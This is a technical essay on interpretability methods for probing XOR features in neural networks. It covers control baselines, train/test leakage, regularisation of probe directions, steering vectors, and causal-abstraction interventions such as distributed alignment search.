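A logistic probe turns its weighted sum into a probability through a smooth S-shaped curve. On a layer with only a and b, it does best by giving every text a probability of 50%, so the "or" rule adds no usable information even though it is 75% accurate. Held-out log loss is therefore useful alongside accuracy on a balanced XOR. The second row shows that this result depends heavily on the details of the probe family. With a cut-off and freely chosen probabilities, the "or" rule provides 0.31 bits.

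Computation can increase usable information, although it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give decryption as an example, and the first row of the table is another. If the information usable by the logistic probe rises from zero to one bit between two layers, the network has made the XOR linearly readable. Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimation error. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples and is larger for more complex probe families.

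Another way to look at a probe's loss comes from Zhu and Rudzicz, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises their work:

loss = label entropy − mutual information + the probe's own error

For the logistic probe on a and b, this is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit. The layer contains all the information needed to compute the XOR, so the entire loss is due to the probe.

Accuracy and information estimates can also disagree simply because a probe is usually right but very confident when it is wrong. Such errors could produce the result in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), where probes on five versions of a vision-language model all beat a random-label control by more than 25 percentage points, yet for three versions the probe's loss exceeded the label entropy. The estimated information for those three would be negative, so the paper counts it as zero.

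Pimentel and colleagues reject limits on the probe. They argue that if the goal is to estimate mutual information, the most accurate probe is always the best, and there is no difference between a layer that encodes a property and a probe that learns it. They show that if the language model BERT produces different activations for different sentences, those activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. By the same reasoning, any layer that determines a and b contains full information about their XOR. This is correct but does little to show what the network did, and they themselves call for a better definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

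Their more practical proposal is to compare a layer with a reduced version of itself. For parts of speech, they replaced BERT's activations with fixed word vectors that ignore the rest of the sentence, and BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For an XOR, the reduced version should keep only the linear readings of a and b. If those readings are perfect, the full layer has no advantage with unrestricted probes. With linear probes, it has an advantage only if it holds more than a and b, such as an interaction between them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a similar quantity, the information in a layer that a permitted probe can use beyond what another variable provides.

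### A procedure for XOR probes

Control tasks are still the usual baseline. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that are too powerful. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), the consensus is that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated control. *Excess Separability* also adds its own baseline, the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the texts.

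For an XOR, the following checks cover the main ways to go wrong:

1. Use equal numbers of all four combinations of a and b in both the training and the test set. Report accuracy for each combination, since the "or" rule fails on exactly one of them.
2. Train linear probes for a, b and their XOR, and compare the XOR score with 75%. With 600 test texts, a score of 75% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so 77% is no evidence of an interaction.
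3. Train a small nonlinear probe on the full layer and on the two linear readings of a and b alone. If it does equally well on both, its success is no evidence that the network combined them.
4. Repeat the linear probe on the network's inputs, on an untrained copy of the network and on a copy with shuffled weights.
5. Shuffle the labels many times and retrain the probe with the same settings.
6. Repeat everything with several random seeds for the probe and, where possible, for the network.
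7. Keep related examples, such as a statement and its negation, on the same side of the train/test split.

The untrained network matters because random layers can already make an XOR readable. It can also be a strong baseline on other tasks. Linear probes for parts of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained version of ELMo and 96.6% on the trained model's second layer. Hewitt and Liang found a clearer difference in selectivity, with 20.6 points for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained one.

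*Refit the Probe* includes a thorough shuffled-label test for parity, with ten shuffles and networks trained from three seeds. The control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) finds that random-label and random-direction controls differ more in their spread than in their averages. A real score should therefore be well outside the range of the control scores, not just above their average.

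Shuffling labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a step's position in the chain of reasoning partly predicted the label, so one control shuffled labels only among activations from the same position. The control probes used the same penalty as the real ones. All 50 real probes had a higher AUC than their controls. For an XOR, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels within each sentence template.

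Seeds matter most when scores are close. Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's first layer was more accurate than one on its second layer with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%), but less accurate with another (97.38% against 97.48%). Ranking the layers by code length gave the same order every time.

Finally, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* proposes that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error it tolerates. For a balanced XOR, the tolerated error has to be below 25%. Otherwise, every layer that linearly represents the basic features would also count as linearly representing their XOR.

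### Scores below 50% and related examples

Marks's experiments show why the split matters. Some probes on the version of LLaMA with shuffled weights, including the probe for truth, scored well below 50%. A probe that has learned nothing useful should score about 50%, and it would be strange for a probe to learn the opposite of the truth from such a network.

This happened because the training and test sets were not independent. Marks drew 80% of the statements and 80% of their negations for training. Across the whole dataset, whether a text mentioned a particular country was unrelated to whether it was true, so any chance correlation between the two in the training set was reversed in the test set. Suppose ten texts mention India, five of them true and five false. If five true and three false ones end up in the training set, both remaining texts are false, and a probe that learned to associate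 India with truth gets both wrong.

The most extreme case is a probe that ignores the activations and always predicts the more common training label. With five true and five false texts, holding one out for testing makes the opposite label more common among the remaining nine, so the probe's accuracy is 0%.

The same dependence can raise or lower an XOR score. A statement and its negation start with the same name but differ in both "not" and truth. Their labels for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" are therefore opposite, so a probe that memorised the city from one would get the other wrong. This kind of leakage can't explain the near-perfect score on that XOR. But the two statements have the same label for the XOR of "not" and truth, so memorising could have helped there.

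Marks reran the probes on 10,000 generated texts, partly to check that the low scores disappear with more data. Keeping each statement with its negation addresses the problem more directly, because the training set then has equal numbers of true and false texts for every country.

### Training while one feature stays constant

Marks also saw a problem for probes that aren't meant to find XORs. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for a on texts in which b is always false. On those texts, a and the XOR of a and b are identical, so the probe can use either. On texts where b is true, the XOR is the opposite of a, so a probe that relies on the XOR may fail.

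How badly it fails depends on how strong the two features are. Write each as +1 or −1. Let a move the activations by A in one direction and the XOR move them by C in another, at right angles, with equal random scatter in both. The best linear probe weights the two directions in proportion to A and C. Its average score is

- (A² + C²)·a when b is false
- (A² − C²)·a when b is true

If the strengths are equal, the second score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. The table gives the accuracy for A = 1 and Gaussian scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5.

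| Strength of the XOR, C | Variance due to the XOR, relative to a | Accuracy, b false | Accuracy, b true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.32 | 10% | 98.2% | 95.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99.6% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 99.8% | 50% |

A stronger XOR makes the probe score better as long as b stays false, so a test set where b is always false can't expose the problem. Lampinen and colleagues found a tenfold gap in variance between an easy feature and a parity. With a gap that size, the loss is only about two points.

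An XOR that is stronger than the basic feature reverses a probe's ranking when the other feature in the XOR changes. On the simplified food axis from BlueDot's puzzle, texts that don't mention food are at −3 if they mention no country and at −1 if they do. A probe trained on these texts learns that higher values mean "country". Among texts that mention food, those that also mention a country are at 1 and the others are at 3, so the probe's AUC falls from 1 to 0.

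Marks's own results fit the idea that some XOR features are stronger than others. Truth probes transferred well from Alice's statements to Bob's, but less well from statements without "not" to negated statements. The XOR of "not" and truth may be a basic feature for the model, so it could be much stronger than the XOR of truth and a name.

Shah replied that this was a familiar problem, because a and the XOR are correlated in the training data. Marks agreed but thought the number of possible XORs made the problem harder, since no dataset can vary everything a language model represents.

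However, a researcher who knows which b to vary can improve the probe a lot by varying it even slightly in the training texts. If a is balanced and independent of b, and b is true in a share q of the training texts, the correlation between a and the XOR is 1 − 2q. In the equal-strength case above, making b true in 10% of the training texts raises a least-squares probe's accuracy on texts with b true from 50% to about 90%.

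Penalizing the probe's weights gives some protection against features that nobody thought to vary. Without a penalty, a least-squares probe weights each direction by its strength divided by the variance of its scatter, so it can rely more on a weak but clean XOR than on a. Suppose a has strength 1 and scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the XOR has strength 0.3 and scatter with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weights are then in the ratio 1/0.25 to 0.3/0.01, or 4 to 30. Multiplying these by the strengths gives contributions to the score of 4 from a and 9 from the XOR. If b was always false in training and then becomes true, the XOR's contribution changes sign and outweighs a's, and accuracy drops from almost 100% to 8%.

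A penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights has the same effect as adding λ to both variances. With λ = 0.25, the weights for a and the XOR are 2 and 1.15, and their contributions are 2 and 0.35. Accuracy is now 99% when b is false and 95% when it is true. The penalty favours a because the XOR needs a weight of 3.3 to match the output a gives with a weight of 1. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas gave the larger readout weights for XORs as a reason why linear probes tend to generalise even though so many XORs are readable.

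The same penalty makes an XOR harder to find when the researcher is looking for one, so no single λ suits both purposes. The researcher also can't choose λ by measuring accuracy on texts with b false. In this example, that accuracy is highest with no penalty, but the probe trained with no penalty fails worst when b changes. The researcher has to choose λ using texts in which b varies, or by intervening on the network.

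## Where information is represented, and what decoding can show

A linear probe can read a feature well in one layer, fail in the next and succeed again in the layer after that. This doesn't mean that the information left and came back. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so if Y is a property of the input X and h₁, h₂, … are the activations of successive layers, then

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h₁) ≥ I(Y; h₂) ≥ …

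This is the data-processing inequality, where I is mutual information. The same rule holds for accuracy if the probe is always the best possible one, because a probe on an earlier layer can start by computing the later layer. When a linear probe's accuracy rises between layers, the network has changed the form of the information without adding any.

The inequality applies to whole layers. A transformer has a separate list of activations for each word, and attention copies information between words. Marks's probes read only the activations at the full stop ending each text. If a probe for the name at the start of the text improved from one layer to the next, attention might have copied information about the name to the full stop, even though the layer as a whole had gained no information.

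### Country in three successive layers

BlueDot's puzzle network has one list of activations per text at each layer, so the data processing inequality applies directly. One solver's linear probes for whether a text mentions a country were right 99% of the time at h1, 43% at h2 and 96% at h3. About half of the texts mention a country, so the answer contains about one bit of information. By Fano's inequality, which relates errors to information, 96% accuracy at h3 requires at least 0.76 bits. Since h2 must hold at least as much information as h3, it also holds at least 0.76 bits about country, even though a linear probe there does no better than guessing.

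Another solver traced how the linear signal disappears. Just before the ReLU that produces h2, a linear probe can still read country with 98.1% accuracy from 53 of the 64 units, compared with 47.6% from the other 11. Those 53 units are negative for nearly every text, so the ReLU sets them to zero and erases the linear signal.

A second copy of the country information survives the ReLU. In this copy, country depends on the distance from a centre in a plane, and a simple distance rule scored 93.1% before the ReLU and 94.8% after it. The step from h1 to the values before the ReLU is linear and can't create a nonlinear code, so h1 must already contain both copies. In the next layer, 16 units are mostly responsible for making country linearly readable again. Each responds to points beyond a line in the plane, on the side away from the centre. The lines face different directions, so the sum of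 the units' outputs approximates the distance from the centre, which a linear probe can read. The network therefore rebuilds the linear signal at h3 from the distance code rather than recovering the copy that the ReLU erased.

The 53 units also show that a feature can be almost perfectly readable where the network can't use it. Changing their values before the ReLU doesn't affect any output as long as the values stay negative.

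### Four claims about one layer

The table applies the first section's three claims about a layer (present, readable, used) to country, and adds a fourth, about location:

| Claim | Evidence for it | Country at h2 |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Any probe, or any later layer, predicts the feature | At least 0.76 bits |
| A stated probe can read it | That probe's accuracy on new texts | Linear 43%, small nonlinear 96% |
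| It is located in certain units or directions | The feature is readable there and not from the rest | Mostly in one plane |
| The network uses it | Changing the activations changes the output as predicted | Yes, according to the interventions below |

The first claim may be nearly trivial for transformers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer. If the same holds after training, the activations in every layer determine the whole input, and so every property of it. ReLU networks like the one in the puzzle can lose information, because a ReLU outputs zero for all negative values.

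*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses three criteria for whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Country meets the third criterion if, for example, a text about soup is mapped near the centre of the plane and the network wrongly answers "country". The error can then be explained by what the layer represents.

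### Why redundancy makes location ambiguous

Suppose four units each carry the same XOR as 0 or 1, and the network averages them and answers "yes" above 0.5. A probe can read the XOR perfectly from any one of them, so a probe limited to a few units will pick one more or less at random. Setting any one unit to zero lowers the average for a true XOR from 1 to 0.75, which changes no answers. Testing the units one at a time therefore suggests that none of them matters, but setting three to zero together turns every "yes" into a "no".

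Dropout makes this problem worse because it increases redundancy and trains the network to tolerate the kind of damage used in the test. A network trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 has learned to work with about half of a layer's units missing. Removing a tenth of them afterwards is milder than an ordinary training step, so we should expect a small effect even if every removed unit carried the XOR.

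The copies can have different forms. Before the ReLU in the puzzle network, removing the linear copy of country would leave the distance code intact. A probe that succeeds with a few units also doesn't show that the rest are irrelevant. The nonlinear probe kept seven of the puzzle layer's 64 units, and those seven were enough, but other sets might have worked as well.

A better test is to replace a whole group of directions at once, to try to change all the copies together, and then train new probes on what remains. If a new probe still succeeds, the information was also present outside the replaced directions.

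### Moving the code for country

One solver of the puzzle applied distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether the network uses its code for country. DAS learns a new set of coordinates by gradient descent. Researchers copy one of these coordinates from a source input to a base input, run the rest of the network, and train the coordinates until the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The solver found that copying a single nonlinear coordinate of h2 from one text to another flipped the network's answer about country.

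The solver who found the distance code tested simpler edits that changed only each activation's position in the plane and kept the other 62 dimensions fixed. Moving texts without a country towards the centre flipped the network's answer 82.1% of the time, and moving texts with a country outwards flipped it 99.2% of the time. The answers for the other seven features changed in only 0.6% to 1.2% of cases.

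These edits depend on a plane from a probe, so the solver also looked for the plane to which the network's country output is most sensitive. The gradient of that output with respect to the 64 activations gives the direction in which a small change affects the output most, and computing it requires no labels or probe. Across texts, 97.3% of the variation in this gradient lay in two dimensions. The plane they span had an overlap of 0.757 with the probe's plane, on a scale where identical planes score 1 and random ones about 0.18. Planes from less accurate probes had an overlap of only about 0.33, so a probe can decode country from a plane that poorly matches the one to which the network is most sensitive.

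Finally, the solver moved every text to the average position in the plane. Accuracy on country fell to 50.1%, while accuracy on the other features fell by at most about two points. The solver concluded that no usable copy of country remained outside the plane, but the result shows only that the network didn't rely on one. The average position is probably near the centre, where the network answers "country", and giving that answer for every text is enough to produce 50% accuracy. Ruling out another readable copy would require a new probe on the other 62 dimensions.

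### Adding a difference vector

Moving texts towards or away from a centre is an unusual way to steer a network. Researchers more often add the same vector to the activations of every input, but this can't control country at h2. On the simplified food axis, adding 2 turns "neither" (−3) into "only a country" (−1), as intended, but it also turns "both" (1) into "only a food" (3), which removes the country.

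A single vector does work for a feature with a linear code. Lampinen and colleagues tested this on the last hidden layer of a network that outputs both an easy feature and the parity of four inputs. For each feature, they took the activations predicted when it is present and subtracted those predicted when it is absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference vector for every test input.

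A large enough multiple of the easy feature's vector flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input and left all its parity answers unchanged. The parity's vector flipped the parity answers without affecting the answers about the easy feature, unless the change was extremely large. Smaller changes were enough to flip the parity answers, as expected, because the parity accounts for much less of the variance.

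The experiment confirms that the network uses these directions, but in this layer the result follows almost automatically from the network's accuracy. If d is a feature's difference vector and w is the weight vector of one of the linear outputs, adding t·d to the layer's activations changes that output by t·(w·d). The term w·d is the difference between the output's average with the feature and its average without it. For an accurate network with two independent features, this difference is large for the feature's own output and close to zero for the other. The same test would be more demanding in an earlier layer, where nonlinear steps follow. Success in the last layer also doesn't show where the network computed the parity.

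### Accurate probes whose directions do nothing

Intervening along a probe's direction can fail even when the probe decodes the feature very accurately. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied how regularising the probe affects this. They compared ordinary least squares (OLS), which doesn't penalise the probe's weights, with ridge regression, which penalises them with strength λ. They used DAS, restricted to linear directions, as a reference because it optimises the effect of interventions and ignores decoding.

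One test used a small transformer that predicts the next symbol produced by a process with three hidden states. The best predictor must track a "belief", the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. The correct prediction for any belief is known exactly. The probes read the belief from the activations for every sequence of one to eight symbols. Emneby and colleagues then changed the activations so that the probes would read a different belief, and compared the transformer's predictions with the correct ones for that belief.

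The other test used the language model Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. The probes read the birth year from the 4,096 activations at layer 8 for the last token of the person's name. Emneby and colleagues copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's activations to another's, then measured how far the model's predicted decade was from the source person's decade.

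| Model | Method | Decoding error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

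The decoding and intervention errors are both mean squared errors, and DAS's decoding error comes from a linear readout fitted to the directions it found. On both models, OLS decoded best, but its direction had almost no effect on the output. On Llama, its intervention error was the same as for making no change. The root mean squared intervention error was 3.7 decades with OLS, 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS, so even the best direction gave only partial control.

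The explanation lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance and n is the number of examples. OLS has λ = 0, so it divides by the variance alone. Even a component unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σ·σ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Dividing by σ² gives a typical weight of σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

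Suppose, for example, that the model uses a component with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, and doesn't use another component with a standard deviation of 0.01. With 8,000 examples and a target with a standard deviation of 1, OLS gives the used component a weight of 0.17 and the unused one a typical weight of 1.1. The unused component barely affects the probe's readings, since 1.1 × 0.01 is 0.011. But it dominates the probe's direction, so copying activations along that direction makes only about 2% of the intended change to the component that the model uses. With λ = 10,000, the weights are 0.15 and about 0.0001, so the direction lies almost entirely along the used component.

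Testing the probe on new data only sometimes exposes the problem. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the Llama prompts, the OLS probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. On the small transformer, the OLS probe was still ten times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences, even though its direction had no effect.

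The small transformer is an extreme case, however. A single component with a variance of 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation, one billionth, is below the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1, and many regression programs would discard such a component. The Llama result is more relevant to everyday probing. There the weight was spread over many components, and even DAS found no effective direction when restricted to the 100 with the most weight.

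Emneby and colleagues recommend fitting probes with a range of penalties λ and choosing the one with the lowest intervention error. Decoding error rises steadily with λ, whereas intervention error falls and then rises. Their best ridge probes did not simply pick out the directions of largest variation. On Llama, the ridge direction mostly had little overlap with the top principal component, which had about 6,700 times as much variance. Its agreement with DAS isn't a coincidence, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

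The study covers one language model and continuous targets, whereas most XOR probes are classifiers. Choosing λ this way also requires knowing how the output should change. The right change is clear for an XOR the network has to output, but not for the XOR of "Alice" and "not", which has no correct effect on the output.

### Steering where decoding fails

*Steerable but Not Decodable* reports the opposite mismatch. The study tested six language models on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, it computed a function vector, which is the average activation for prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average for prompts with none. It then added a multiple of this vector to the activations for new prompts without examples.

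The study first tested decoding with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate layer and checks whether the right token is among the ten highest-scoring. With a 10% accuracy threshold for both methods, steering and decoding both worked in 58 of the 72 combinations of model and task. Only steering worked in the ten from the previous section, only decoding worked in three, and neither worked in one. In Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training, adding a vector at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens never scored above 5.6% at any layer.

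The nonlinear probe that recovered the answer in five of those ten cases had 1,024 hidden units, so it was not small. It succeeded most clearly in recovering the first letter of a word in one version of Gemma, where it scored 91.2% and the logit lens scored 8.1%. An identical probe trained on shuffled labels scored 34.6%.

The five remaining cases are weaker evidence that the answer was absent. Three of them involve the colour of an object. The probes scored 82% to 88% on this task, but the shuffled-label probes scored 88% to 99%, because so few colours are possible that a list of ten guesses covers almost all of them. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the layer contains the right colour.

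Differences in scoring may also explain part of the gap. For most tasks, steering succeeded if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the logit lens succeeded only if it decoded the answer's first token immediately. On Llama, the logit lens did best on capitals at layer 32, the last layer, where it is effectively the model's own prediction of the next token. This means the unsteered model was not about to name the capital, and there may have been no computed answer to decode. A function vector can make later layers carry out a task they otherwise would not, so successful steering shows that changing a layer affects the output, but not that the layer already held the answer.

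### When the mapping does the work

Interventions seem to give better evidence than decoding, but a flexible enough intervention has the same weakness as a flexible probe. Sutter and colleagues examined causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. Researchers apply an invertible mapping to a layer's activations and assign some of the resulting coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. They then swap those coordinates between inputs and count how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output when the corresponding variables are swapped. DAS is one way to learn the mapping.

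Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, and that every possible output can be produced by setting the activations of any one layer. The mapping can then recover both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and set the activations so that the network produces that output.

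They also trained such mappings in practice. In one task, a network must decide whether two pairs of items match, meaning that the items are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The answer is the opposite of the XOR of the two comparisons. Nonlinear mappings reached over 80% accuracy on this task even for a network with random weights. In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. Nonlinear mappings reached 100% accuracy for randomly initialised Pythia models. The 410-million-parameter Pythia began to learn this task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer mapping was almost perfect throughout the model's training. Linear mappings followed the model's progress much more closely.

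However, the nonlinear mappings failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Sutter and colleagues conclude that generalisation should play a central role in these tests. They also find it intuitive to trust the linear mappings more, but say they can't justify this formally.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and illustrate it with an XOR example. Suppose an algorithm computes whether the first two inputs are the same (B₁), whether the last two are the same (B₂), and then whether B₁ and B₂ are the same. Another system stores only B₁ and the final answer, which it computes directly from all four inputs. B₂ is true exactly when B₁ and the final answer are the same, so a nonlinear mapping can define a coordinate for B₂. Changing that coordinate while keeping B₁ fixed changes the stored final answer, so the output changes as it would in the algorithm. The test succeeds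 even though this system never compares B₁ with B₂.

They accept that such a system implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the mapping gives control over the system. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs. For example, if a child really compares two relations, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the pictures. A mapping that has little to do with how the system works gives no reason to expect success on new inputs.

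Restricting the mapping to linear functions only partly helps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a language model in which one direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They imagine adding a unit that records the subject's grammatical gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. A linear mapping can still make gender appear to control the verb.

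For example, suppose the unit is −2 for masculine and 2 for feminine, and the verb direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man" is then at (−2, −1) and "the woman" is at (2, −1). Replacing the component of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions with that of "the woman" moves "the man" by (2, 2), to (0, 1), and the verb becomes plural. This happens because the two inputs differ in the unit, and swapping along the diagonal turns part of that difference into a change along the verb direction. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used DAS with linear mappings and found such parasite features in real models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks.

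This matters for XORs because many of them are linearly readable but serve no purpose in the model, so each could mislead in the same way as the gender unit. A linear mapping could combine the XOR of "Alice" and "not" with a direction that controls whether a model answers "true", which would make it seem that the model uses this XOR to judge statements. One check is to swap only the part of the learned direction that separates the inputs. In the gender example, that part is the gender unit, and swapping it has no effect.

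The evidence that the puzzle network uses its code for country is fairly robust to these objections. The patch on a learned nonlinear coordinate would be weak evidence by itself, but the edits to the distance from the centre follow a simple rule, and the gradients give a similar plane without using labels. A further test would be to choose the plane using texts about some countries and foods, then move texts about others.
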